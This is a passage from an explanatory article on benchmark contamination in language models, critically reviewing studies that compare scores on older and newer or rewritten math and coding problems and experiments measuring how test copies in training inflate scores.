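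However, a recently published problem may not be new. Eight AIME 2025 problems had similar versions already online, including the first one, which is to find the sum of all number bases b greater than 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, these numerals stand for b + 7 and 9b + 7, and someone had already asked on Quora for which b the first divides the second. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, the number b + 7 must divide 56. Because b is greater than 9, b + 7 can only be 28 or 56, so b is 21 or 49 and the answer is 70.

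Models could have learned this step from the Quora page, though many would have found it anyway. Such overlaps can only raise the 2025 scores, so comparing them with the 2024 scores may understate the effect of exposure.

### The uncertainty in a comparison of two contests

A contest with 30 problems is a small sample of the problems its organizers could have set. Suppose a model solves 21 of the 30 problems in an old contest (70%) and 15 of the 30 in a new one (50%), and that it either always solves a given problem or never does. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary with the choice of problems, is

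√(0.7 × 0.3/30 + 0.5 × 0.5/30) ≈ 0.124

or about 12 percentage points. The observed gap of 20 points is only 1.6 standard errors. Even if both contests came from the same pool of problems and the model had seen none of them, a gap at least this large in one direction or the other would occur about one time in ten.

Running the model 100 times on each problem would not help, because it would solve the same 21 and the same 15 each time. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a paper on training methods, makes the general point that repeated runs reduce the noise on each problem but do not add independent problems. Real models solve some problems only in some runs, and more runs average out this variation but not the variation from the choice of problems.

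Balunovic and colleagues ran each model four times and calculated confidence intervals as if the 120 answers to a 30-problem contest were independent. At a score of 50%, this gives a margin of about ±9 points, which is reasonable for measuring how well the model does on those particular problems. But for comparing one year's problems with another's, the margin for each contest could be as large as ±18 points, depending on how consistently the model solves or fails each problem.

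Testing more models does not solve this either. If the 2024 problems happened to suit language models, many models would score above the human line together. So many models scoring 10 to 20 points above it is weaker evidence of contamination than the same result across many separate contests. QwQ-32B-Preview's score is harder to explain this way, because its gap of 40 points is more than three standard errors and far larger than the gaps of other models on the same problems.

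A drop from 60% to 50% in one model's score would reach two standard errors only with about 200 problems on each side of the cutoff. AIME takes more than six years to produce that many. Programming sites publish problems faster, but smaller drops are still uncertain there. Jain and colleagues report that Codestral, a coding model from Mistral, solved 36.5% of problems from before February 2024 and 28.3% of later ones. If all 511 LiveCodeBench problems were spread evenly over the months, the standard error would be a little over 4 points, and this drop would be slightly under two standard errors.

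### When new contests become too easy

By 2026, the best models scored too high on older and newer contests for a comparison to show much of a drop. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026. If this reflects its accuracy on unfamiliar problems, exposure to an older contest of the same difficulty could raise its score there by only about three percentage points.

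The dates do not fully rule out that GPT-5.5 saw the 2026 problems in training. Both contests took place in February, and OpenAI published its report on the model in April. Balunovic and colleagues had usually tested models within hours or days of a contest, too soon for a developer to add the problems to the training data. Two months leave more time to add them, especially in the later stages of training. Still, a score of 97% on both contests so soon after they took place makes it very unlikely that the model can solve problems at this level only after copies of them have accumulated for years.

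The researchers behind the MathArena website have retired most of their original contests and added harder tests. One of these, Apex, has 12 problems from 2025 contests that four leading models failed in every attempt. By May 2026, the best score on Apex was 80%. Apex would be a poor choice for a time-split comparison. The researchers chose its problems because those models failed on them, so the models' low scores do not show how they would do on typical new problems. The problems had also been public for many months by the time newer models reached 80%, so better reasoning and exposure could both have contributed to the improvement.

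Another new test, ArXivMath, takes its questions from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers and has new versions every month. GPT-5.5 scored 74% on it. This approach regularly supplies difficult questions with known dates, but how researchers derive a question from a paper can affect the results of a time-split comparison.

### Research papers that produce no drop

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn theorems from these papers into questions with a single answer that takes at least five steps to reach. They gave the 1,643 questions that remained after human checks to eight models with different cutoffs, and found no drop in accuracy on questions from papers published after each model's cutoff. Accuracy averaged 2.2 points higher on the later papers.

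They then made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing important words from the abstracts of papers in the same collection. Accuracy on these questions fell slightly after the cutoff. It fell more on blanks from the papers behind RealMath, an earlier benchmark that had also shown no drop on questions derived from theorems. The table gives the changes.

| Questions | Models | Change after the cutoff, in points |
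|---|---|---|
| Derived from theorems | 8 | +2.2 on average |
| Blanks in 400 abstracts from the same collection | 3 | −0.7, −1.5 and −2.3 |
| Blanks in the abstracts behind RealMath | 3 | −3.5, −3.8 and −5.3 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a drop in scores at the training cutoff depends heavily on how researchers write the questions. They think rewriting a paper's material makes it hard for a model to recall the paper, even if it was in the training data.

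The blanks from their own collection only weakly support this conclusion. The 400 abstracts have five blanks each, or 2,000 in total. If half come from before the cutoff, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points, or more if blanks in the same abstract tend to be easy or hard together. Drops of 0.7 to 2.3 points could easily be chance. The RealMath blanks are better evidence because all three models did worse by 3.5 points or more, but the models answered the same blanks, so their results are not independent.

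The questions derived from theorems may also have become easier over time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the growing number of papers may include more trivial results, which would explain why accuracy rose and could hide a drop. Some of the questions may not be new, even if the papers are. One of their examples, from a June 2024 paper, concerns a sequence of numbers that always rises or always falls and stays between −K and K. Given a rule g that sets the length of a window from its starting point, the solver must say how far along the sequence to look to be sure of finding a window in which the terms differ by less than ε.

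A reader can derive the bound as follows. The first window starts at 0, and each later window starts where the previous one ended. If the terms in a window differ by ε or more, the sequence moves by at least ε in that window. It can move by at most 2K in total, so this can happen in at most 2K/ε windows. One of the first ⌊2K/ε⌋ + 1 windows must then meet the condition, and the bound is the starting point of the last of these windows. Mathematicians knew this argument well before 2024, so a model with an earlier cutoff could have learned it from older papers. If many of the questions are like this one, the date of the paper is weak evidence of whether a question is familiar to the model.

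### Rewording the LiveCodeBench problems

Zhang and colleagues also tested their explanation on programming problems. They had o4-mini reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same solutions still worked, then gave both versions to GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The clear drop in scores on the original problems disappeared on the reworded ones.

This could have happened in two ways. If the models did worse on the reworded old problems, they had probably relied on the familiar wording, which would support the original inference that the drop came from exposure. If they instead did better on the reworded new problems, o4-mini may have made those problems clearer, and the original gap may have had more to do with how the problems were written than with exposure. The size of the gap alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so researchers who use this method should also compare the scores on each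 side of the cutoff.

The result also seems to conflict with the training experiments in which reworded copies raised scores considerably, but those models were trained on the copies intensively, just before the test. A model whose trillions of training tokens included a LeetCode problem only a few times may have learned to link the problem's wording to a solution without being able to use that link when the wording changes.

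A third test used multiple-choice questions about dated events on Wikipedia, whose answers a person would have to look up. Rewording the questions reduced GPT-4o-mini's drop from 7.6 to 5.0 points and turned GPT-4's drop of 1.0 point into a gain of 2.8. GPT-4o-mini's remaining drop is unsurprising, since rewording a question does not give a model information about events after its training.

### Tracing answers back to the papers

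Zhang and colleagues used influence functions to see why the two kinds of questions behave differently. These functions estimate how much a model's probability of giving a certain answer would change if one training document counted slightly more in training. For each of 40 papers from OLMo 2's public training data, they wrote a blank question and a derived question. They then ranked 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, by their influence on the model's answer.

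The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the blanks but only 17.5% of the derived questions. It was among the top three for all of the blanks and a quarter of the derived questions. This is consistent with blanks drawing more directly on a particular document. But part of the difference is almost inevitable, because each blank is surrounded by most of the abstract, and a document that contains the same sentences is likely to rank high.

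Seven of the 40 source papers (17.5%) ranked first among 10,000 documents, while a random ranking would almost never put even one there. Some of the derived questions were therefore still strongly connected to their source. The analysis does not show whether this connection made a correct answer more likely, and 40 papers are a small sample.

Zhang and colleagues warn that contamination can be present even when scores do not drop on newer questions. Their material illustrates how a paper can be in the corpus, and even influence the answer, without producing a visible gap between scores on old and new questions. The same caution applies to recent results on programming problems.

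### A curve that can hide a break

Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *InteractBench*, looked for signs of exposure in 322 programming problems in which part of the input is hidden. In one, a program must find the third zero in a hidden list by querying only the sums of chosen stretches of it. The problems come from Codeforces, AtCoder and two international programming competitions. Even strong models fail many of them, so exposure could raise scores substantially. GPT-5.2, for example, solved 54% on a single attempt.

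Li and colleagues plotted the scores of six recent models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They found gradual changes and no sharp break. However, each point on their curves is the average score on all problems from a given year onward, which smooths out a break.

Suppose a set covers ten years with equally many problems in each, and a model solves 60% of the problems from the first eight years and 40% of those from the last two. If each point on the curve is the average score for that year and all later years, the curve starts at 56% and falls to 50% in the seventh year, 47% in the eighth and 40% in the ninth. The 20-point drop between the eighth and ninth years then appears as a gradual decline, with no yearly step larger than 7 points.

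Li and colleagues also did not align the curves with each model's cutoff, so readers cannot tell where to expect a break. Their result makes a very large effect of exposure less likely for these models, but it cannot rule out a moderate one. A better test would score each year separately, counting from each model's cutoff. A model with an earlier cutoff could serve as a control, as GPT-4-Turbo did for LiveCodeBench. Problems published between the two cutoffs would be new to the earlier model and possibly familiar to the later one, while a change in their difficulty would affect both. Researchers who need a closer match in difficulty can also write new problems modeled on the old ones.

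## Comparing scores on old problems and newly written equivalents

Researchers who don't want to wait for new contests can write their own problems and try to make them like the old ones in every way except that models haven't seen them. If a model scores 80% on a benchmark and 72% on equally hard problems it cannot have trained on, the 8-point gap is an estimate of how much its benchmark score is inflated.

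Some researchers write fresh problems of the same kind, with new stories and solutions. Others alter the old problems, for example by changing the numbers. Fresh problems may be harder or easier on average than the old ones. Altered problems are simpler to compare because each has an original, but they still partly match the training data of a model exposed to the originals, and even a small change can make a problem harder.

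### GSM1k, a fresh counterpart to GSM8K

The best-known set of fresh problems is GSM1k, which Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They work at Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations. For each new problem, their annotators looked at three GSM8K problems with the same number of solution steps, then wrote another with that number of steps, without help from a language model. In one of the new problems, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants to make $24, so he has to sell them at $44 each.

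The annotators wrote 2,108 problems. Other annotators solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and 1,419 problems passed. A quality audit reduced these to 1,375. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than those in GSM8K, so Zhang and colleagues removed 170 to match the answer sizes, which left 1,205.

They then checked the match in three ways:

- They showed 19 people sets of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and paid them for finding the odd one out. They succeeded in 21.8% of 1,205 attempts, where guessing would give 20%. The difference is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be chance.
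- They gave 14 people 15 minutes for each set. On average, these people solved 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems.
- They tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models trained on text from before GSM8K existed, and found little difference between the sets.

The last two checks are weaker than they look. If the reported spread is the variation between people, the difference in human solve rates has a standard error of about 0.4 problems, so GSM1k could be somewhat harder than GSM8K. The two older models are poor at arithmetic and fail most problems in both sets, so a modest difference in difficulty would hardly show in their scores. The results for newer models are more reassuring, because many of them, strong and weak, scored about the same on both sets. If GSM1k were much harder, their scores should have fallen too.

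Some models did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, by up to 8 percentage points. For a model that solves 60% of the problems, the standard error of the gap is about 2 points, so a gap of 8 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but a gap of 2 or 3 points in a single model could easily be. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for patterns within model families. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did better on GSM8K in almost every version and size. The frontier models of the time, including the GPT-4, Claude and Gemini models, had minimal gaps.

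Even the models with large gaps could solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k but still solved over half of its problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters.

To see whether memorization explained the gaps, Zhang and colleagues calculated the probability that each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test set. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger gaps, with a reported r² of 0.36. But the paper also gives 0.36 as the correlation itself, which would make r² only 0.13. Kendall's tau, another measure of the same relationship, is 0.29, which fits a correlation of 0.36 better than the 0.6 implied by an r² of 0.36.

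Several models did not follow the pattern. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest gaps but assigned the test set a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on machine-generated feedback about solution steps gave the model information about GSM8K solutions without including the problems themselves. They also point out that developers may collect training data similar to a benchmark, or choose the version of a model that scores best on it. A gap between GSM8K and GSM1k scores can therefore come from over-adaptation to GSM8K, even if the training corpus contains no copies of its problems.

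### What has happened to the two sets since

Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first but promised to release it by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard, which used GSM1k, has been labeled "deprecated" since January 2025. Five models on it score above 95%, led by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 96.6%. Scale AI has since posted the questions and answers on its *gsm1k* page on Hugging Face, a data-sharing site. Newer models may have trained on them, which would hide inflation on GSM8K.

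GSM8K no longer separates the best models either, since several had passed 95% by mid-2024, but researchers still use it for small or experimental ones. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares GSM8K and GSM1k scores for SDAR-Chat, a family of models that generate text by refining several tokens at once. Scores were 2–7% lower on GSM1k. One 4-billion-parameter model fell from 86.1% to 82.6%, a drop of about two and a half standard errors. The paper states that GSM1k could not have appeared in any existing training corpus, which was a safe assumption in 2024 but no longer is. However, exposure to GSM1k would have made the drop smaller.

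*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports signs that four small models, including Qwen3-4B and Falcon3-3B-Instruct, had been exposed to GSM8K. The paper used the CoDeC detector, which tests whether a model assigns a problem lower probability when another example from the same set comes before it. This happened for 21% to 78% of GSM8K problems, depending on the model, but for none of the problems in a version of GSM8K with redefined arithmetic operators. The paper concludes that only memorization of the original text can explain the difference. Another explanation is that an example with redefined operators helps a model predict later text that uses the same redefinitions, regardless of what the model has memorized.

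### Why frontier models had small gaps

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the small gaps in frontier models' scores. The models may reason well enough to solve new problems even if they trained on GSM8K, or their developers may have been more careful to keep GSM8K out of the training data. Zhang and colleagues lean toward the first explanation because Mistral Large, the strongest Mistral model, was the only one in its family without signs of a gap, and it seems unlikely that Mistral cleaned the data for that model alone.

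The argument is plausible but relies on one model, and a company can improve its filtering between releases. A rough calculation also suggests that a small gap is weak evidence of clean data. If Phi-2 would have solved 52% of GSM8K without exposure and gained 6 points from it, exposure let it solve one in eight of the problems it would otherwise have failed. Mistral Large scored 87.5% on GSM1k in Scale AI's leaderboard, so it failed 12.5% of the problems. If exposure helped it in the same proportion, its GSM8K score would be only 1.6 points higher. The standard error of the gap at that level is about 1.3 points, so the comparison would probably not have detected the effect.

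Small gaps between GSM8K and GSM1k scores cannot show that frontier developers kept GSM8K out of their training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 96.6% of GSM1k, so training on every GSM8K problem could have raised its GSM8K score by only about 3 points.

A small amount of exposure can also have little effect on weaker models. The Llemma models, whose training data are public, trained on a very small number of GSM8K problems. They assigned the test set a high probability, but their scores on the old and new problems barely differed. Those scores were not near the maximum, so the likelier reason is that a few copies in a large corpus made little difference.

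### Four ways to alter a problem

Researchers can alter old problems in several ways, which test for different things. The table shows four changes to the earlier problem about a farmer who packs 60 eggs into cartons of 12.

| Change | Altered problem | Answer | Is a memorized "5" still right? | Does dividing still work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New names | 60 rolls, bags of 12 | 5 | yes | yes |
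| New numbers | 84 eggs, cartons of 12 | 7 | no | yes |
| Irrelevant clause | 60 eggs, 9 of them brown, cartons of 12 | 5 | yes | yes |
| Old method fails | 60 eggs, the first carton holds 12, each later one holds one more | 4 | no | no |

In the last version, the first four cartons hold 12 + 13 + 14 + 15 = 54 eggs, and the remaining six do not fill the fifth. A changed problem can show that a model relies on a memorized answer only if the change makes that answer wrong. To show that a model applies a familiar technique without checking whether it fits, the changed problem must require a different method.

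In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tried the first three kinds of change. They turned 100 problems from the GSM8K test set into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 problems. They also made versions with extra clauses. In one problem without extra clauses, a 60-minute call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. Two added clauses lower the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and take 25% off bills over $10, which brings the total to $18.

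The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the 25 models.

| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

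Changing only the names had little effect on average accuracy, while changing the numbers lowered it more. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation and argue that the models match patterns from training instead of reasoning formally.

The drop in accuracy after adding two relevant clauses is poor evidence for either claim, because the longer telephone problem requires more steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will fail more often on problems with more steps, even if it has never seen GSM8K.

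### Chance and larger numbers

The drop with new names and numbers is more relevant to contamination, but it may be partly chance. Each of the 50 altered sets contains one version of each of the 100 problems, as does the original set. If the original set were no easier for a model than the altered ones, its score would be one more draw from the same distribution. For Gemma2-9b-it, the altered sets average 79.1% with a standard deviation of 3.0 points, so the original score of 87% is 2.6 standard deviations above the average. For Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, the original score is about 1.7 standard deviations above, which could much more easily be chance.

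Mirzadeh and colleagues used a test that treats the original score as exact and compares it with the average of 50 sets. That average has a standard error of only about 0.4 points, so even a small difference looks significant. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected that the test should allow for uncertainty in both scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under those assumptions, but they do not share them.

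*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the open models with a method that accounts for all versions of a problem sharing a template, and found a significant change in 8. The other 12 may also have been affected, since 100 templates are too few to detect a small drop reliably. Chance alone would produce a significant change in about one model in 20, so the results do not suggest that the whole effect is chance.

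They also found that the altered problems contain larger numbers than the originals. They measured this by adding the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each problem. For the egg problem, 60 and 12 give 1.78 + 1.08 = 2.86. With 1,764 eggs and cartons of 28, the total is 4.69. The method is still division, but a model is more likely to make a mistake in calculating the answer, 63. After they allowed for the size of the numbers, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked for larger numbers and judged that the range did not increase much, but they looked at the digits in final and intermediate answers, not at the numbers in the questions.

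For two of the eight models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned in training. They tested only open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier.

A control model can help show how much of a score drop comes from the loss of memorized answers and how much from harder problems. Suppose the tested model falls from 80% to 72% on the altered problems, and a similar model that never saw the originals falls from 78% to 75%. The control's 3-point drop must come from difficulty or chance, so the best estimate of the first model's inflation is 8 − 3 = 5 points. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) makes this correction by subtracting the gap of a clean Llama 2 model. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends using a panel of such models, so that researchers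 can compare sets of problems that are equally hard for the panel.

The control has to be about as capable as the tested model, or the same change to a problem may affect the two differently. Human scores have a similar weakness, since changing 60 eggs to 1,764 hardly matters to a person with a calculator but may make the problem harder for a small model that does its own arithmetic.

### Irrelevant clauses

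Scores in *GSM-Symbolic* dropped most when problems included clauses that were meant not to affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

This mistake is not evidence of contamination. A memorized answer would still be right if the clause were the only change, and a model that had never seen GSM8K could misread the clause just as easily. Some readers might also take the clause as a hint that the small kiwis should not count.

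*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on LessWrong, tested this possibility with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of Mirzadeh's group worked, had not released the problems with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems. Accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. But GPT-5.5 judged the new clauses to be truly irrelevant in only 117 of the problems. On those, accuracy fell by at most 2 points, not distinguishable from zero.

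Most of the original drop may therefore come from ambiguous questions. However, the audit may have disproportionately kept clauses that are easy to ignore, and GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the clauses, while a second auditor model kept 36%. Accuracy did not fall significantly on the clauses the second auditor kept, either.

### When the old method no longer works

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) altered 279 of the hardest problems in MATH. Twelve doctoral students wrote a simple and a hard version of each problem, both with new answers. The method that solves the original problem also solves the simple version, which usually differs only in its numbers, but it fails on the hard version.

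Of the 279 problems, 164 came from MATH's training set, which developers may openly train on, and 115 came from its test set. The same people altered both groups in the same way, so the test problems serve as a control. If a model's accuracy drops more on the training problems, exposure to the originals is a more likely reason than harder numbers in the new versions. The table gives accuracy in percent on the originals and the simple versions.

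| Model | Training set: original | Training set: simple version | Test set: original | Test set: simple version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 93.9 | 93.3 | 94.8 | 97.4 |
| GPT-4o | 68.9 | 61.0 | 64.3 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 59.1 | 50.0 | 58.3 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.1 | 35.4 | 24.3 | 26.1 |
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.8 |

MetaMath-13B scored 25 points lower on newly written equivalents of the training problems than on the originals, but no lower on equivalents of the test problems. Most of its success on the original training problems apparently came from having seen those exact problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a smaller difference in the same direction. o1-mini solved about 94% of both the training and test problems, and rewriting them made no visible difference to its scores.

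The Qwen model belongs to the same family as the one that reproduced more than half of MATH-500 from truncated problems, but its score fell only about 4 points on the test problems. That is five problems out of 115, a difference that chance could easily produce. Its exposure may have raised its score only modestly, or the gain may have carried over to the simple versions because they use the same method.

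All 18 models did much worse on the hard versions. The score of o1-mini fell from 94.3% on the originals to 78.5%, and GPT-4o's from 67.0% to 39.4%. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the hard versions are more difficult, so the drop doesn't measure how inflated the original scores were. To find out how much of the drop came from misapplied methods, they read 20 wrong solutions from each of two models and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorization.

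In one example, the original problem is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from ten around a table sit in consecutive seats. Of the 120 possible groups, 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people speak in a random order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second speaker must then be the middle person, which happens in a third of the orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the hard version in half of 20 attempts, but it sometimes reduced it to the original problem and answered 1/12. Such errors come from familiarity with a method, and a model could make them without having been trained on the original problem.

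Newer models can still be sensitive to small changes in a problem's text. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a competition on how models solve olympiad-style problems, reports that GPT-5.2's accuracy on one problem fell from 100% to 60% after rewording, and that typing errors reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on another from 60% to 30%. The organizers chose these problems to illustrate such drops, so these examples do not show how common the drops are or whether exposure caused them.

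### Rewording a problem without changing its answer

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, tested five open models on 200 GSM8K problems and two reworded versions of each. A language model changed the names and sentence structure but kept the numbers and the answer. Rewording can itself change difficulty. Opoku and Banahene mention that on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday language, paraphrasing alone produced a gap of about 21 points in clean models. They therefore also wrote 60 new, unpublished problems and reworded them the same way, because a gap on these problems cannot come from exposure.

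No model did significantly better on the original GSM8K wording than on the reworded versions. The differences ranged from 2.5 points in favor of the reworded versions to 4.5 points in favor of the originals. In the first run, a length limit cut off many answers. With a higher limit, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 93.0% on the originals and 93.8% on the reworded versions.

They then tested what this method can miss by fine-tuning four models on the original wording of 100 problems. Relative to problems left out of the fine-tuning, accuracy rose by an average of 25 points on the original wording and 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. Comparing the two wordings would have shown a gap of only 6 points. The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that exposure can inflate both scores even when a model does equally well on original and reworded problems.

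## How much seeing a problem raises the score

Signs of exposure don't show how many points a model gained from it, so researchers measure the gain more directly by training models themselves. They put a known number of copies of a test into one model's training corpus and compare its score with that of a model trained without the copies. If the copies cover the whole test, every problem is familiar (c = 1), so the inflation is the difference between the two scores.

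### Copies of MATH in a pretraining corpus

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) did this with the MATH test set in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, a newer version of *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*. They trained models of five sizes from scratch, from 34 million to 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The training data was educational web pages mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems and their solutions. The copies replaced web text, so the total amount of training stayed at 20 tokens per parameter.

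Models trained on 10 or fewer copies of the problems scored barely higher than uncontaminated models, which solved almost none. Scores jumped at around 100 copies, and some heavily contaminated models came close to 100%. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

A hundred copies is a very large number for models this small. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up 2% of the largest model's training text and about 20% of the smallest model's. A benchmark is unlikely to make up that much of a real pretraining corpus, but it could easily make up that much of a small fine-tuning set.

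The models had learned to recite solutions without learning any mathematics. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, no model scored above 0.04%, or two problems out of 5,000. More capable models may behave differently, because they have some skill to combine with what they remember. For example, the models that Opoku and Banahene fine-tuned on GSM8K problems also improved on unseen paraphrases.

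Schaeffer and colleagues also found a grading error in EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks. One of its grading methods gave MATH's own reference solutions a score of only about 70%, because the program removed the box around the final answer before trying to read it. They helped correct this in August 2025. Older MATH scores from this method may be too low by more than the inflation that many contamination studies try to detect.

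### One copy and the estimated floor

Schaeffer and colleagues also measured loss, which can reveal effects too small to change a score. The loss is the average of −ln p over the tokens of the reference solution, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. It falls as developers use larger models and more training, but with diminishing returns. Schaeffer and colleagues described this with a curve:

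loss = E + K × C^(−α)

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, and E, K and α are constants estimated from the models. As C grows, the last term shrinks toward zero and the loss approaches E, the estimated lower limit for any amount of computation with the same kind of corpus.

For models trained without the test, the estimated floor, meaning the loss on the test that would remain even with unlimited computation, was 3.594. Almost all the models trained with even one copy of the test had a lower loss than that. If that estimate is right, one copy reduced the loss more than unlimited computation could have without it. With 316 copies, the estimated floor fell to 0.0347.

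The result is good evidence that a single copy leaves a measurable trace in a small model, but it is little help in judging whether that copy raised the score. A loss of 3.594 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−3.594), or about 3%, for each correct token, and a model can do somewhat better than that and still have no chance of reproducing a solution. The floor of 3.594 is also extrapolated from five small models. The true floor may well be lower, because 3% seems low for text full of standard algebra.

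### Reciting a solution and choosing a letter

In the training text, each MATH answer came at the end of a worked solution, so a model that relied on memory had to reproduce the steps to reach it. A model predicts each token from the text so far, including what it has already written. After a wrong token, that text no longer matches the memorized solution, and the model may fail to reproduce the rest. If it has a 99% chance of getting each token right, it will reproduce a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time.

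The grader of a multiple-choice question often just compares the probabilities that the model gives to the options, so exposure only has to make the correct option more probable than the others. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured how much this helps in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* by training models on web text with copies of questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, again at 20 tokens per parameter. The table gives accuracy in percent.

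| Parameters | No copies | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Twelve copies raised the 350-million-parameter model's accuracy by 25 points, whereas 10 copies of MATH barely changed the accuracy of a model of nearly the same size. The comparison is rough, because the subjects differ and a model can get many multiple-choice questions right by guessing. But it fits the idea that a model needs far fewer repetitions to learn a short answer.

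Schaeffer and colleagues describe the survival of a memorized solution with a formula. They found that the loss at the t-th token is usually close to E + A × t^(−α), with new constants, because a model becomes surer of a memorized text as it goes along. The probability of reproducing all T tokens is the product of the individual probabilities, which gives approximately

P(T) = exp(−E(T − 1) − A(T^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α))

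If E is clearly above zero, the chance of reproducing a solution falls exponentially with the solution's length. If E is practically zero, the chance depends on how quickly the model becomes more certain. With A = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the model reproduces 100 tokens 17% of the time and 400 tokens 2% of the time. With the same A and α = 2, the chance stays above about 90%, however long the solution is. The most heavily contaminated models came close to the last case.

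The length of a solution gives less protection if the model can reach the answer without recalling all of it. If a web page lists only "601" as the answer to a contest problem, a model can learn to link the problem to that number, much as it would link a multiple-choice question to a letter. A capable model may also need to remember only one key step to work out the rest.

Recall also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen. The program always takes the most probable token at temperature 0 and draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities at temperature 1. A solution whose correct tokens each have a probability of 60% therefore comes out perfectly at temperature 0 but almost never at temperature 1. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for models with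 10 copies or fewer. For the largest model with 316 copies, accuracy fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that sampling at a high temperature can distinguish memorization from real ability. This is less certain for capable models, because one unlucky token can also ruin a long derivation. The uncontaminated models in their study solved too few problems to show how much temperature harms reasoning.

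### Forgetting during pretraining

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from a 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla, which found that this ratio made the best use of a fixed amount of computation. Many developers now train on much more text than that. Bordt and colleagues note that OLMo-7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, was trained on 17.5 times the Chinchilla amount, and Llama 3 70B on more than 10 times.

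Exposure matters much less in such long training runs. When Bordt and colleagues spread 12 copies of each question through the training of their smallest model, accuracy rose by 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount, but they could no longer detect a difference at 15 times that amount. In another run, they inserted all the copies between one and two times the Chinchilla amount, then continued with new text. By seven times that amount, the model had lost its whole advantage, even on questions it had seen 144 times. When they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using new text, the forgetting stopped before it was complete.

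Adding four copies each of four benchmarks to the training data of a partly trained OLMo-7B raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, that gain had shrunk by 87%, to about 2 points.

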